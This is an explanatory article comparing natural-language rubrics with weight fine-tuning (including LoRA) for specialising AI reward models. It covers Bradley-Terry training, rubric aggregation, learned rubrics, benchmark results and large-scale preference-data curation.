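# Natural-language rubrics versus weight fine-tuning for specialising AI reward models

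## What a reward model is and the two ways to specialise it

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the answers of another AI system, usually a large language model such as the one behind a chatbot. Developers use the scores to train that system, or to pick the best of several answers to the same question. Reward models came into wide use with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method best known for its use in ChatGPT.

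What counts as a good answer depends on the task. A medical researcher may want every qualification spelled out, while a customer asking about a refund wants two sentences. A general reward model therefore often needs specialising to a domain, a kind of task with its own prompts and standard of a good answer. Developers can do this by rewriting the criteria that the reward model reads or by changing its weights, the internal numbers that training sets.

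*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a training loop in which the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a frozen copy of its starting version.

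### Scalar reward models

The most common kind of reward model, a scalar reward model, outputs one number per answer and normally takes no written criteria as input. Developers build one by attaching a small linear layer to a language model, which turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a score. They then train it on preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one.

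The labels are choices and the outputs are numbers, so training needs a link between the two. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supplies it. Each answer has a hidden positive strength p, and the chance that a person picks A over B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the score, gives:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

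Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives about 0.73, and a two-point lead gives about 0.88. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a score of 4.5 has no meaning by itself.

Fitting the model means choosing weights that make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each pair, training minimises this loss:

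loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is about 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and about 2.13 when it trails by two. Each training step widens the gap in favour of the chosen answer. The gradient on that gap is proportional to the probability the model still gives to the rejected answer, so pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little further effect.

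This procedure does not give the model the reason an answer was better. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers about Schrödinger's cat. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct answer, 4.47 to a copy with a single wrong word ("entanglement" for "superposition"), and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer. The scores alone do not show whether length caused the error, and there is no instruction to edit, so the remedy is different training data.

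### Judges and rubrics

A judge is a language model that serves as a reward model by reading instructions and writing a verdict or a score. Its input typically contains the user's prompt, one or more answers, a description of what to look for and a required output format. In a widely used template that Lambert reproduces, the judge is instructed to compare two answers impartially on factors such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, give a short explanation, and then write a letter for the winner or for a tie. Other judges rate one answer at a time, often from 1 to 10.

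The written criteria form a rubric. One rubric in Lambert's book has ten items for judging responses to a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit. The items include hard rules, such as naming exactly five distinct artefacts, and looser principles, such as using language that stimulates curiosity. People can write a rubric, a language model can draft it, and some methods learn it from data.

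A rubric with several items needs a way to turn them into one reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compare two. Under explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion separately, and a formula combines the results:

reward = (w1 × c1 + … + wk × ck) / (w1 + … + wk)

Here w is the criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not, though c can also be a graded score. These rubric weights are a few numbers in the formula, separate from the billions of weights inside the judge. Gunjal and colleagues set 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. An answer that meets one essential and one optional criterion but misses an important one would get (1.0 + 0.3) / 2.0, or 0.65. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length.

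Under implicit aggregation, the judge receives the whole list of criteria, labelled by importance, and gives one overall rating. This avoids hand-tuned weights, but nobody can directly inspect how the judge trades off the criteria. In experiments on medicine and science, Gunjal and colleagues got their strongest overall results with this method. They describe fixed weighted sums as easier to control and interpret but sometimes brittle, and say the choice depends on the application.

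### Early history

Rewards that depend on text predate current chatbots. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda mostly from DeepMind, Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed a reward function conditioned on natural-language instructions, citing earlier experiments by Bahdanau and colleagues. They saw the instructions as human-readable task labels and hoped that language would help a reward model generalise in ways people could predict.

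In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic then brought written principles into the training of assistants. They showed a language model a conversation, two possible replies labelled (A) and (B), and a principle, such as choosing the less harmful reply. They used the probabilities the model gave to (A) and (B) as the preference label. They wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. This produced 182,831 labels about harmlessness, which they mixed with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness to train an ordinary preference model.

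Constitutional AI in this form used written principles to make preference labels, then trained a preference model's weights on those labels. The preference model did not take the principles as input, so changing them would affect the policy only after new labelling and training. A judge model that takes its rubric as input when scoring removes that delay.

### The choice, stated formally

A judge scores an answer y to a prompt x as f(x, y; c, φ), where c is the rubric's text and φ is the judge's weights. Specialising by text replaces c with a new rubric c′ and leaves φ unchanged. Specialising by weights trains the judge on examples from the domain, which changes φ to φ + Δφ, and c can stay the same. A scalar reward model has no c, so it can be specialised only through its weights. Developers can also combine the two methods, and some train the weights once so that the model will follow whatever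 principles it later receives.

For example, suppose a judge has scored two answers to the same question on accuracy and brevity, and two departments weight those criteria differently.

| | Accuracy | Brevity | Research total (0.8, 0.2) | Customer-service total (0.3, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Answer B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

A scores higher than B for research (0.78 to 0.74), but B scores higher for customer service (0.84 to 0.48). The judge is the same in both cases, and the ranking flips where accuracy carries exactly three quarters of the weight.

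A scalar reward model cannot rank A first for research and B first for customer service if the prompt doesn't indicate the department. It gives A and B one score each, so its ranking will be wrong for one of the departments. The company could fine-tune one model on research preferences and another on customer-service preferences and keep both sets of weights, or it could mark the department in the prompt.

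The example also assumes that the accuracy scores of 0.9 and 0.7 are right. *JudgeProfile* (2026) separates how a judge compares answers on each attribute from how much each attribute counts in its overall judgment. Across 21 judges, it found substantial agreement on the attributes even where the judges chose different winners. New rubric weights can address that kind of disagreement. But if the judge cannot recognise a wrong drug dose, giving accuracy more weight only amplifies the mistake. A more detailed rubric may help, for instance by stating the correct dose, but whoever writes it has to know what to include.

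### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning continues training on new examples and can change every weight in the model. The fine-tuned model is as large as the original, so specialising for ten domains requires ten complete copies.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains a small addition instead. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself. Take one weight matrix W0 with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes it and uses:

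W = W0 + BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r, the rank, is far smaller than d or k. Only B and A change during training. B starts at zero, so the model is identical to the original when training begins. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536, about 0.4% as many.

The pair of matrices, called an adapter, can be stored in a separate file. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the saved weights for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A developer can add BA to the original weights without slowing the model, then subtract it before adding the adapter for another task. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* points out that servers can also hold many adapters beside a single copy of the base model. This weakens one practical argument for rubrics,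 because specialising a model's weights no longer requires a second full model.

LoRA loses little quality compared with full fine-tuning on most datasets of the size used for specialisation. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets and fell behind once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. It also found that LoRA did markedly better with adapters on all layers than with adapters on the attention layers alone, which was the setup Hu and colleagues had used. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), full fine-tuning did at least as well as LoRA in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA recovered a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement while training 3.1% to 12.6% of the parameters.

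LoRA does need its own learning rate, the size of each training step. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes it as more sensitive to this rate than full fine-tuning is. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the full fine-tuning rate in Thinking Machines' experiments and about 33 times in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. A comparison that gives both methods the same rate may therefore make LoRA look worse than it is. All of these results come from models that generate text, so applying them to reward models is an inference, though a reasonable one.

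### Accuracy, forgetting and negative transfer

The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it scores the better answer above the worse one. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) measures this on chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests whether a model can pick the one correct answer out of four, where guessing yields 25%, and adds questions with several equally valid answers. *RM-Bench* tests whether a reward model can detect subtle errors and avoid favouring answers for their length or formatting. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a judge can tell a correct answer from a subtly wrong one on 350 hard pairs, each shown in both orders.

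Researchers still use such benchmarks to compare rubric methods, as *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) does with RewardBench and RewardBench 2. But their right answers are fixed in advance, so a judge could score well on all four and still ignore a change from the research weights to the customer-service weights.

Accuracy also gives precise definitions to two kinds of harm that specialising can cause. Forgetting is a loss over time:

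forgetting = accuracy on the old domain before fine-tuning − accuracy on the old domain afterwards

Suppose a reward model ranks 85% of medical pairs correctly, but only 78% of the same pairs after fine-tuning on customer service. This kind of loss is called catastrophic forgetting when it is large.

Negative transfer is a loss from sharing:

negative transfer = accuracy on a domain after training on it alone − accuracy on it after joint training with others

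If a model trained only on medical pairs scores 85% on medicine, and one trained on both medical and customer-service pairs scores 82%, the negative transfer is three percentage points. A negative value would mean that the extra data helped. The jointly trained model may not have forgotten anything, since it may never have been better at medicine.

The distinction between forgetting and negative transfer matters because fixing one can cause the other. Mixing old medical examples into the customer-service training may prevent forgetting, but it also trains one set of weights on two standards, which can cause negative transfer. Separate adapters avoid both problems if the system loads the right one. Rewriting a rubric causes no forgetting in the weights because it does not change them, and restoring the old text restores the old judge. However, a single rubric that covers two domains can still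 do worse on each than separate rubrics would.

A policy can also forget, independently of its reward model. If it trains only on customer-service prompts, it may get worse at medical questions even if its reward model still ranks medical answers perfectly, because it never produced a medical answer to be scored. A reward model that has forgotten medicine harms a policy only when someone uses it to score medical answers. Reward models are tested for forgetting on preference pairs, and policies on the quality of their own answers. Much of the literature on forgetting, including the work Lambert collects in a chapter on regularisation, concerns policies, so its findings need a separate check before being applied to reward models.

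## The case for rewriting the rubric and leaving the weights alone

Supporters of rewriting the rubric argue that a doctor or a support manager who has never trained a model can read the standard, object to a line and change it within minutes, and can undo a mistake just as quickly. The approach also works on commercial models that outsiders can use but cannot train.

Supporters also argue that a standard takes few examples to learn. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RewardHarness*, point out that human annotators pick up a standard from a small calibration set and then apply it at scale, while reward models typically need hundreds of thousands of labelled comparisons. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, similarly argue that a small set of criteria governs human preferences, and that most labelled comparisons therefore repeat what earlier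 ones showed.

One appeal of rewriting a rubric is that anyone can see what changed and why. For example, an early version of one guideline in RewardHarness, a system that judges edited photographs, gave a score of 1 or 2 to cartoonish or heavily stylised results unless the user had requested a change of style. This marked down edits where the user wanted something impossible, such as polar bears in a grassy savannah. The later version exempts impossible scenes that the user asked for and keeps the penalties for bad blending, floating objects and warped faces.

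Editing a rubric is less predictable than this example suggests, because a judge reads its whole prompt together and a change to one part can alter how it applies another. *SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) describes this risk for prompts in general. Its method can keep chosen clauses word for word while a model rewrites the rest, but the paper reports that behaviour could still change when the text was locked. So a developer who edits one line of a rubric still has to re-test the judge on cases it used to get right.

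### Learning a rubric from 70 comparisons

Xie and colleagues, at Alibaba and Ant Group, set out to learn rubrics from preference pairs without changing any weights. They used Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, to write the criteria. Their main source of pairs was HelpSteer3, a set of human-labelled comparisons, from which they took the general chat portion. The method has five steps:

1. The model receives a user's prompt, two answers and the label for the better one. It writes criteria that should rank the better answer first.
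2. A judge ranks the same two answers using those criteria, and the program compares the ranking with the label.
3. If the ranking is wrong, the model receives an account of the failure and revises the criteria. It gets up to ten attempts.
4. The program pools the criteria from many pairs and selects a small set with little repetition.
5. The model organises that set into a few broad headings, each with concrete checks beneath it.

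The second and third steps distinguish this from simply asking a model for a rubric. On HelpSteer3, the first drafts correctly ranked 86.1% of the pairs they were written from, and repeated revision raised this to 95.8%. But passing the check only means that the criteria favour the better answer in the pair they came from. If that answer happened to contain a table, a criterion that rewards tables would pass.

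*Open Rubric System* (2026), which proposes a rival method, raises a version of this objection, that criteria drawn from chosen and rejected answers can inherit those answers' quirks. Its judge instead starts from a fixed general guideline and derives specific criteria from the differences between the two answers it is comparing, without seeing which one was preferred.

The fourth step needs a way to measure repetition. Xie and colleagues turn each criterion into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then calculate the set's coding rate, a quantity from information theory:

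C = ½ log det( I + EᵀE / (ε²n) )

Each column of E is the embedding of one criterion, and n is the number of criteria. EᵀE is a table of how similar each criterion is to every other, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a tolerance, set to 0.5. The determinant, det, grows with the volume that the embeddings span, so the coding rate is higher when the criteria point in different directions than when they overlap.

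For example, with embeddings of length one and natural logarithms, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves the rate at 0.80, while adding an unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10. Adding a copy of either criterion to that unrelated pair lowers the rate to 1.07, because the copy increases n without adding anything new.

Finding the best subset would mean comparing a huge number of combinations, so the program greedily adds whichever criterion raises the coding rate most, stopping when the gain falls below 0.002. It processes the preference pairs in batches of ten and ends after two consecutive batches with too little gain. On HelpSteer3, the gain turned negative at the sixth batch, so the process ended after the seventh, having used 70 pairs and selected about 60 criteria.

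The coding rate measures variety, not correctness, so a strange criterion can score well because nothing else resembles it. Showing that the selection helps therefore requires tests on other data, which Xie and colleagues ran. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, criteria chosen at random scored 79.11% on RewardBench 2, and criteria chosen by coding rate scored 82.27%. Checking criteria against the label had a less even effect. Revision without the check still reached 81.98% on RewardBench 2, but it reached only 85.79% on RM-Bench, compared with 88.11% with the check.

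The finished rubric has four checks under each of five headings: factual accuracy, compliance with the user's requirements, clarity, completeness, and faithfulness to the tone and context of the conversation. Under one check, the judge should prefer answers that state their assumptions when information is missing. Under another, it should prefer concise wording. The learned rubric beat two well-known handwritten judging prompts, although a thoughtful person could have written much of it without any data. With Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from the same family, it averaged 84.60% over four benchmarks, while the handwritten prompts averaged 82.25% and 81.99%.

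### What the rubric adds to a judge

Qwen3-8B averaged 81.84% across RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench without a rubric, and the learned rubric added 2.76 points. Showing the same judge five labelled comparisons in its prompt, with no criteria, lowered the average to 79.32%, so criteria learned from examples helped this judge more than a few raw examples did.

Most of the improvement came from RewardBench 2, where Qwen3-8B rose from 74.37% to 80.91%. Xie and colleagues break down the results on that benchmark for Qwen3-32B, which improved by a similar amount. Its score on questions with several equally valid answers rose from 56.86% to 82.35%, and its safety score rose by about ten points, but its mathematics score rose by only 0.55 points. A rubric can specify how to treat equally good answers, but the judge model still has to do the mathematics itself.

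The gain also depended on the pairing of rubric and judge. Qwen3-14B's score on RM-Bench fell from 87.70% to 83.15% when it used the rubric learned from HelpSteer3. A second rubric, which Xie and colleagues learned from AI-labelled comparisons, instead raised the score to 88.72%. Both rubrics give plausible general advice, and a reader could not have told from their wording that one of them would make this judge less accurate.

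It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the elaborate selection procedure. Xie and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method that infers written principles from preferences. With Qwen3-8B, the earlier method averaged 84.45%, 0.15 points lower than the new one, and with Qwen3-14B it scored about a point higher. With Qwen3-32B, the new method scored 2.72 points higher. The comparison is stronger evidence for learning written criteria from examples than for any particular way of doing so.

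To see whether a rubric learned from chat would help elsewhere, Xie and colleagues broke down the RM-Bench results for Qwen3-32B:

| Type of task | Without rubric | With rubric | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 70.37 | 77.00 | +6.63 |
| Mathematics | 89.29 | 91.89 | +2.60 |
| Code | 74.90 | 76.95 | +2.05 |
| Safety: requests to refuse | 94.68 | 96.64 | +1.96 |
| Safety: requests to answer | 85.42 | 85.35 | −0.07 |

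The judge seems to adapt general advice to each task. In one programming example, the heading about following requirements led it to catch a function that returned the wrong data type, which it had missed before. In a mathematics example, the heading about accuracy led it to penalise rounding too early. On the hardest chat pairs, accuracy rose from 36.95% to 50.90%. Guessing would score 50%, so the rubric mostly removed a bias towards the wrong answer.

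These results provide little evidence about specialising reward models. Xie and colleagues used one fixed rubric for every benchmark, so they tested whether general criteria improve a general judge. They did not test a medical rubric on medicine, for example, and they acknowledge that highly specialised domains may need criteria learned from examples in those domains.

### Does the rubric beat a trained model?

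In the work's main result, a judge with a rubric learned from 70 pairs outperformed Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model that other developers had trained on 26 million pairs. Both use Qwen3-8B as their backbone. The judge averaged 84.60%, compared with 81.98% for the Skywork model.

That comparison credits the rubric with too much. Qwen3-8B without a rubric had already reached 81.84%, nearly level with the trained model, and on RM-Bench it was more than four points ahead. Its general training had made it a good judge before anyone collected the 70 pairs. A different backbone gives a very different picture, as the published scores for Llama-3.1-8B, an older open-weight model from Meta, show:

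| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no rubric | 92.93 | 74.37 | 86.90 | 73.14 | 81.84 |
| Qwen3-8B, learned rubric | 93.50 | 80.91 | 88.28 | 75.71 | 84.60 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B, trained | 93.70 | 78.20 | 82.60 | 73.40 | 81.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no rubric | 76.21 | 43.80 | 55.99 | 61.71 | 59.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, learned rubric | 79.80 | 45.36 | 58.57 | 63.57 | 61.83 |
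| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, trained | 97.80 | 86.50 | 96.00 | 83.40 | 90.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, learned rubric | 95.81 | 86.90 | 89.49 | 83.18 | 88.85 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the rubric adds 2.4 points, but the model with trained weights scores 29 points higher than the judge with the rubric. The trained Llama model has the best average of any system in the comparison. It beats Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger general model from Anthropic, even when Claude has the rubric. It also beats Qwen3-235B with the rubric, at 89.30%, though that model is about 30 times its size. This result rules out the claim that rubrics have made training on large preference datasets unnecessary, but it doesn't settle which method gains more from the same examples, because Skywork's developers had far more labelled data.

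Xie and colleagues describe their rubric as a multiplier of the backbone's ability. The Llama results fit that description, since the rubric helped but could not make a weak judge as good as a strong one. They also report that a policy trained on their judge's choices did well in tests that control for length and style.

The judge with the rubric also takes more compute to run. Xie and colleagues took a majority vote over ten judgments for each comparison on RewardBench 2, five on RewardBench and JudgeBench, and one on RM-Bench, and each judgment included written reasoning. At five votes, comparing 100,000 pairs of answers takes 500,000 judge calls, while a scalar reward model processes each answer once and generates no text. Voting does not explain the rubric's advantage over the same judge without one, since both used the same number of votes and the gap on RewardBench 2 stayed at six to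 seven points even with a single vote. But voting does make the comparison with a scalar model less equal than the scores suggest.

### Adapting a frozen judge to image editing

Zhang and colleagues test specialising more directly. Their judge receives a photograph, an instruction such as adding an object, and two to four edited versions to rank. The judge is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, and its weights stay frozen. A second model, a version of Claude, maintains a library of written guidelines and analysis procedures and selects the relevant ones for each case.

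The library starts empty. Zhang and colleagues supplied 100 human preference examples, about 70 for learning and 30 for checking. In each round, the judge ranks the learning examples, and Claude studies the judge's reasoning to diagnose the errors. Claude proposes a new guideline if the judge lacked a criterion, or a procedure if it misread the image, such as reading out any text in the picture before scoring. The system keeps a change only if it raises accuracy on the checking examples.

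The judge averaged 30.3% across four tests on its own and 45.7% with the finished library. EditReward, an earlier reward model built by fine-tuning the same backbone on 200,000 preference pairs, averaged 42.0%. This is better evidence for rewriting the rubric than the Qwen3-8B result, because the judge started out poor at the task and the examples came from the task's domain.

Most of the frozen judge's average lead over EditReward, however, came from ranking three edits, where it scored 46.7% and EditReward scored 36.0%. The two systems were within a point of each other at ranking two edits and tied at ranking four. Unlike EditReward, the frozen judge also had Claude choose its guidelines for each case, and its procedures could trigger further model calls to count objects or read text. The result therefore supports the whole system built around the frozen judge, and how much the written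 criteria contributed is unknown.

Adding a line to the library does not reliably improve the judge. Only 8.1% of proposed changes to guidelines passed the check on held-out examples, compared with 41.4% of changes to procedures. Accuracy on those examples stalled while the library grew to 13 entries, and rose again only after the system began to prune entries. The final library had three guidelines and four procedures.

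### Tuning rubrics to expert writing

A domain may also have a standard that existing judges get wrong. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a study from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed one section from each of a set of academic papers, had a model write a replacement of similar length, and asked strong language models to judge the two versions. The judges preferred the machine-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. With rubrics that GPT-5.6 had helped to design, they scored the machine-written section higher every time.

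One reason was that those rubrics listed the claims, methods and results a section might mention, so they rewarded text that crammed the whole paper into each section. Human authors lost points for details they had left out on purpose.

Li and colleagues revised the instruction that a model follows when it writes a rubric for a new paper, rather than editing each rubric by hand. They gave an optimising model the current instruction, the average gap between the scores of the human and machine text, and the cases where the machine text scored higher. The model then proposed a revision meant to favour the human text for its quality rather than for superficial signs of who wrote it. A length limit forced it to merge criteria instead of adding more.

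One test of rubric rewriting used 52 sections from 13 papers, with eight papers for learning and five for validation. On the validation papers, the human text scored 4.2 points below the machine text before the revision and 2.76 points above it afterwards. The revised rubrics rewarded selection, economy and keeping to the section's purpose.

The optimiser was set up to rank human text above machine text, so it could have learned to detect human authorship instead of good writing. In a further test, Li and colleagues compared human papers with text from GPT-5.6, and the human lead was 1.39 points for well-written papers and 0.37 for poorly written ones. This counts against the concern, because a simple detector of human authorship would be unlikely to show that difference.

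Li and colleagues ran a small check with themselves as the readers. They trained a model against the tuned rubrics and compared its writing with the untrained model's, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on story continuations. They did not include a model trained on ordinary rubrics, so the check cannot show how much the tuning added. The tuned rubrics also scored the experts' original text above the machine's, but the researchers did not test whether human readers agreed.

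Even a tuned rubric needed a capable judge. Qwen3.5-27B, the weakest of the four judges Li and colleagues compared, still rated machine text above human text for stories and Wikipedia articles. Training on Wikipedia writing raised the score only from 2.7 to 4.0, on a scale where the human text scores 10. Li and colleagues think the gain was small partly because the judge used during training was weak.

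### When rewriting does not help

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case where rewriting the rubric failed. The judge rated 54 directories of software code from 1 to 5 and was scored on how often its rating exactly matched a reference rating. It tended to be too generous. For example, a service that would eventually run out of memory and crash got 4 out of 5 for robustness from the judge and 1 from a human expert.

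Over six rounds, Wahi changed the judge's prompt and tested it again:

| Round | Change | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.30% |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 44.44% |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in backend code | 46.30% |
| 4 | Instructions to verify step by step | 44.44% |
| 5 | Score limits for a similar fault in user interfaces | 42.59% |
| 6 | Explanation before the score instead of after it | 51.85% |

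Four rounds of rewriting the rubric's content brought no improvement. The only gain came in round six, when the rubric's wording stayed the same but the judge had to write its explanation before giving a score. Wahi concludes that written advice can have little or no effect on a judge, while the order of its output constrains what it can do. The round-six change was still an edit to the prompt, so it is consistent with leaving the weights alone, but it is evidence that better criteria won't fix every error.

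Wahi tested the judge on only 54 directories. It matched the reference scores on 23 to 25 of them in each of the first five rounds and on 28 in the sixth. Wahi ran each version once and used models from a single family. Senior engineers had rated only 15 of the directories, and a model calibrated to their ratings supplied the reference scores for the other 39. Failed rewrites may also be normal. If one change in twelve helps, which is roughly the rate at which RewardHarness accepted new guidelines, four failures in a row would happen about 70% of the time. Wahi's judge may therefore have needed many more rewrites and a check to discard the bad ones.

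More attempts at improving a rubric can overfit it, just as training can overfit weights. When Wahi tuned the code judge's prompt on 15 directories, the judge matched 80% of the human ratings there, but with the same prompt it matched 51.9% on the full set of 54. A developer who learns a rubric from a few dozen examples therefore needs to label more examples to test it on.

A rubric that a model writes without such a check can make a judge worse. In *Beyond Rubrics*, an 8-billion-parameter judge scored 81.42% on RewardBench with no rubric and 76.92% with model-written rubrics. On RewardBench 2, its score fell from 55.86% to 54.37%.

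Making a rubric clearer also may not bring judges closer to human experts. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges apply the same rubrics, found the clauses the judges disagreed on most, and had a model reword those clauses without using human labels. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and general dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved by the margin Han and Kim had set in advance.

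## The case for fine-tuning the weights

Some standards are hard to write down. An experienced doctor may see at once which of two explanations would better suit a worried patient, yet be unable to state a rule for making such choices. Lambert traces RLHF to hard-to-specify problems like this and describes people's preferences as often "inexpressible". With fine-tuning, the doctor can label pairs of answers instead of stating a rule, and training adjusts the weights until the model makes similar choices, including ones the doctor could not have explained.

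A rubric also relies on what the judge already knows, while fine-tuning on preference pairs labelled by pharmacists, for example, could teach a model which drug combinations are dangerous.

A judge can also cost more to run than a scalar reward model, which generates no text. The judge may write several hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) for each score, and training a policy can require millions of scores.

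### How developers fine-tune a reward model

The developer first collects prompts from the domain, obtains at least two answers to each, and asks experts to label the better one. A narrow domain helps because its labels are more likely to reflect a single standard. *GFRIEND* (2025), for example, built medical pairs from the consultation site iCliniq and limited them mainly to one specialty or disease area.

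Both answers in a preference pair should ideally come from the policy that the reward model will later score. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) describes a problem that can arise otherwise in medical models that read images. Expert labels are expensive, so developers often use an existing reference answer as the preferred one. The reference answers were shorter and more structured than the model's own, and the model learned to copy their length. It got better at separating preferred from rejected answers without becoming more accurate about medicine. The study trained the policy directly on the pairs, but a separate reward model could learn the same shortcut.

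A general reward model is usually a better starting point than a plain language model, because it already ranks most answers sensibly and the new pairs only need to cover what is different about the domain. With a few thousand pairs, a LoRA adapter is a reasonable first choice because it loses little quality at that scale and is easy to remove. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss, typically with a low learning rate and few passes through the data, because a large model can memorise a small dataset.

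Before training, the developer sets aside some answer pairs, keeping all answers to the same prompt on the same side of the split. The developer then uses held-out pairs from the new domain to check whether the model has learned the standard and to decide when to stop training, and held-out pairs from the old domains to check whether it has forgotten what it learned there.

Developers may repeat the cycle of labelling and training several times. *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) describes a pipeline in which manual labels first train a judge that reasons before choosing. The judge then selects high-quality pairs, which are used to train a Bradley-Terry model. Finally, the developers use active learning, where the current model helps select the next training examples. The scarce human labels thus shape a much larger training set, and the final model still takes little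 compute to run.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI (2025) fine-tuned reward models on a very large scale. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written at least part of the text in over 99% of the pairs, and many of the labels were unreliable. The team selected and corrected 26 million pairs in two stages.

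The first stage had eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. For each pair, language models described the task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good answer needed. They also wrote a guideline for judging the pair. Human annotators used these notes to label a smaller set. The annotators had to look up factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code.

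Each round trained a reward model on labels from language models and tested it against the human labels. The program then looked for more pairs like the ones it found difficult:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and k = ⌈8 × (1 − p)⌉ if p > 0.5

Here p is the probability the reward model gave to the human's choice, k is the maximum number of similar pairs to retrieve, and the brackets mean rounding up. The method retrieved up to eight new pairs for a wrong prediction, four for a correct one with p = 0.6, and one for a correct one with p = 0.95. Several language models labelled the new pairs by vote, with similar human-labelled pairs in their prompts as examples.

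The second stage needed no further human labels. A pair stayed in the dataset if a "gold" model, trained only on human-verified pairs, agreed with its label and so did either the best reward model from the first stage or the language-model judges. In a sample check, people agreed with 86% of the labels that this filter kept and 92% of those it reversed.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues used the 26 million pairs to train scalar models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. For an experimental version, labelled 40M, they added discarded pairs with their labels reversed. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks.

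| Reward model | Parameters | Average |
|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the best earlier open model | 70 billion | 73.8 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 70.9 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 75.2 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 79.3 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 85.8 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 8 billion | 88.6 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model beat an earlier one about 40 times its size. Llama-3.1-8B finished 6.5 points ahead of Qwen3-8B after training on the same pairs, even though Qwen3-8B is a much better judge before this training. The best model to prompt as a judge may therefore not be the best one to fine-tune.

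The trained models were weaker on tasks where a judge needs to work through a problem. On JudgeBench, the Llama model scored 80.0, while o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, scored 86.2 at its highest effort setting. The Llama model scored higher than o3-mini on knowledge questions (76.6 versus 67.5) but lower on code (78.6 versus 100).

### More data or better data?

Liu, Zeng and colleagues studied the effect of curation on an earlier version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. They trained reward models on all the data accumulated by each round of the first stage:

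| Training data | Score at the start | Score after eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Uncurated pairs | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Pairs filtered without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Pairs filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus pairs with reversed labels | 73.0 | 83.0 |

A further 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage did not improve the model beyond its starting point. About 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the mixture, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter one. Large datasets can help, but pooling whatever preference data is available does not. One model trained on nearly all the popular public datasets averaged 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset.

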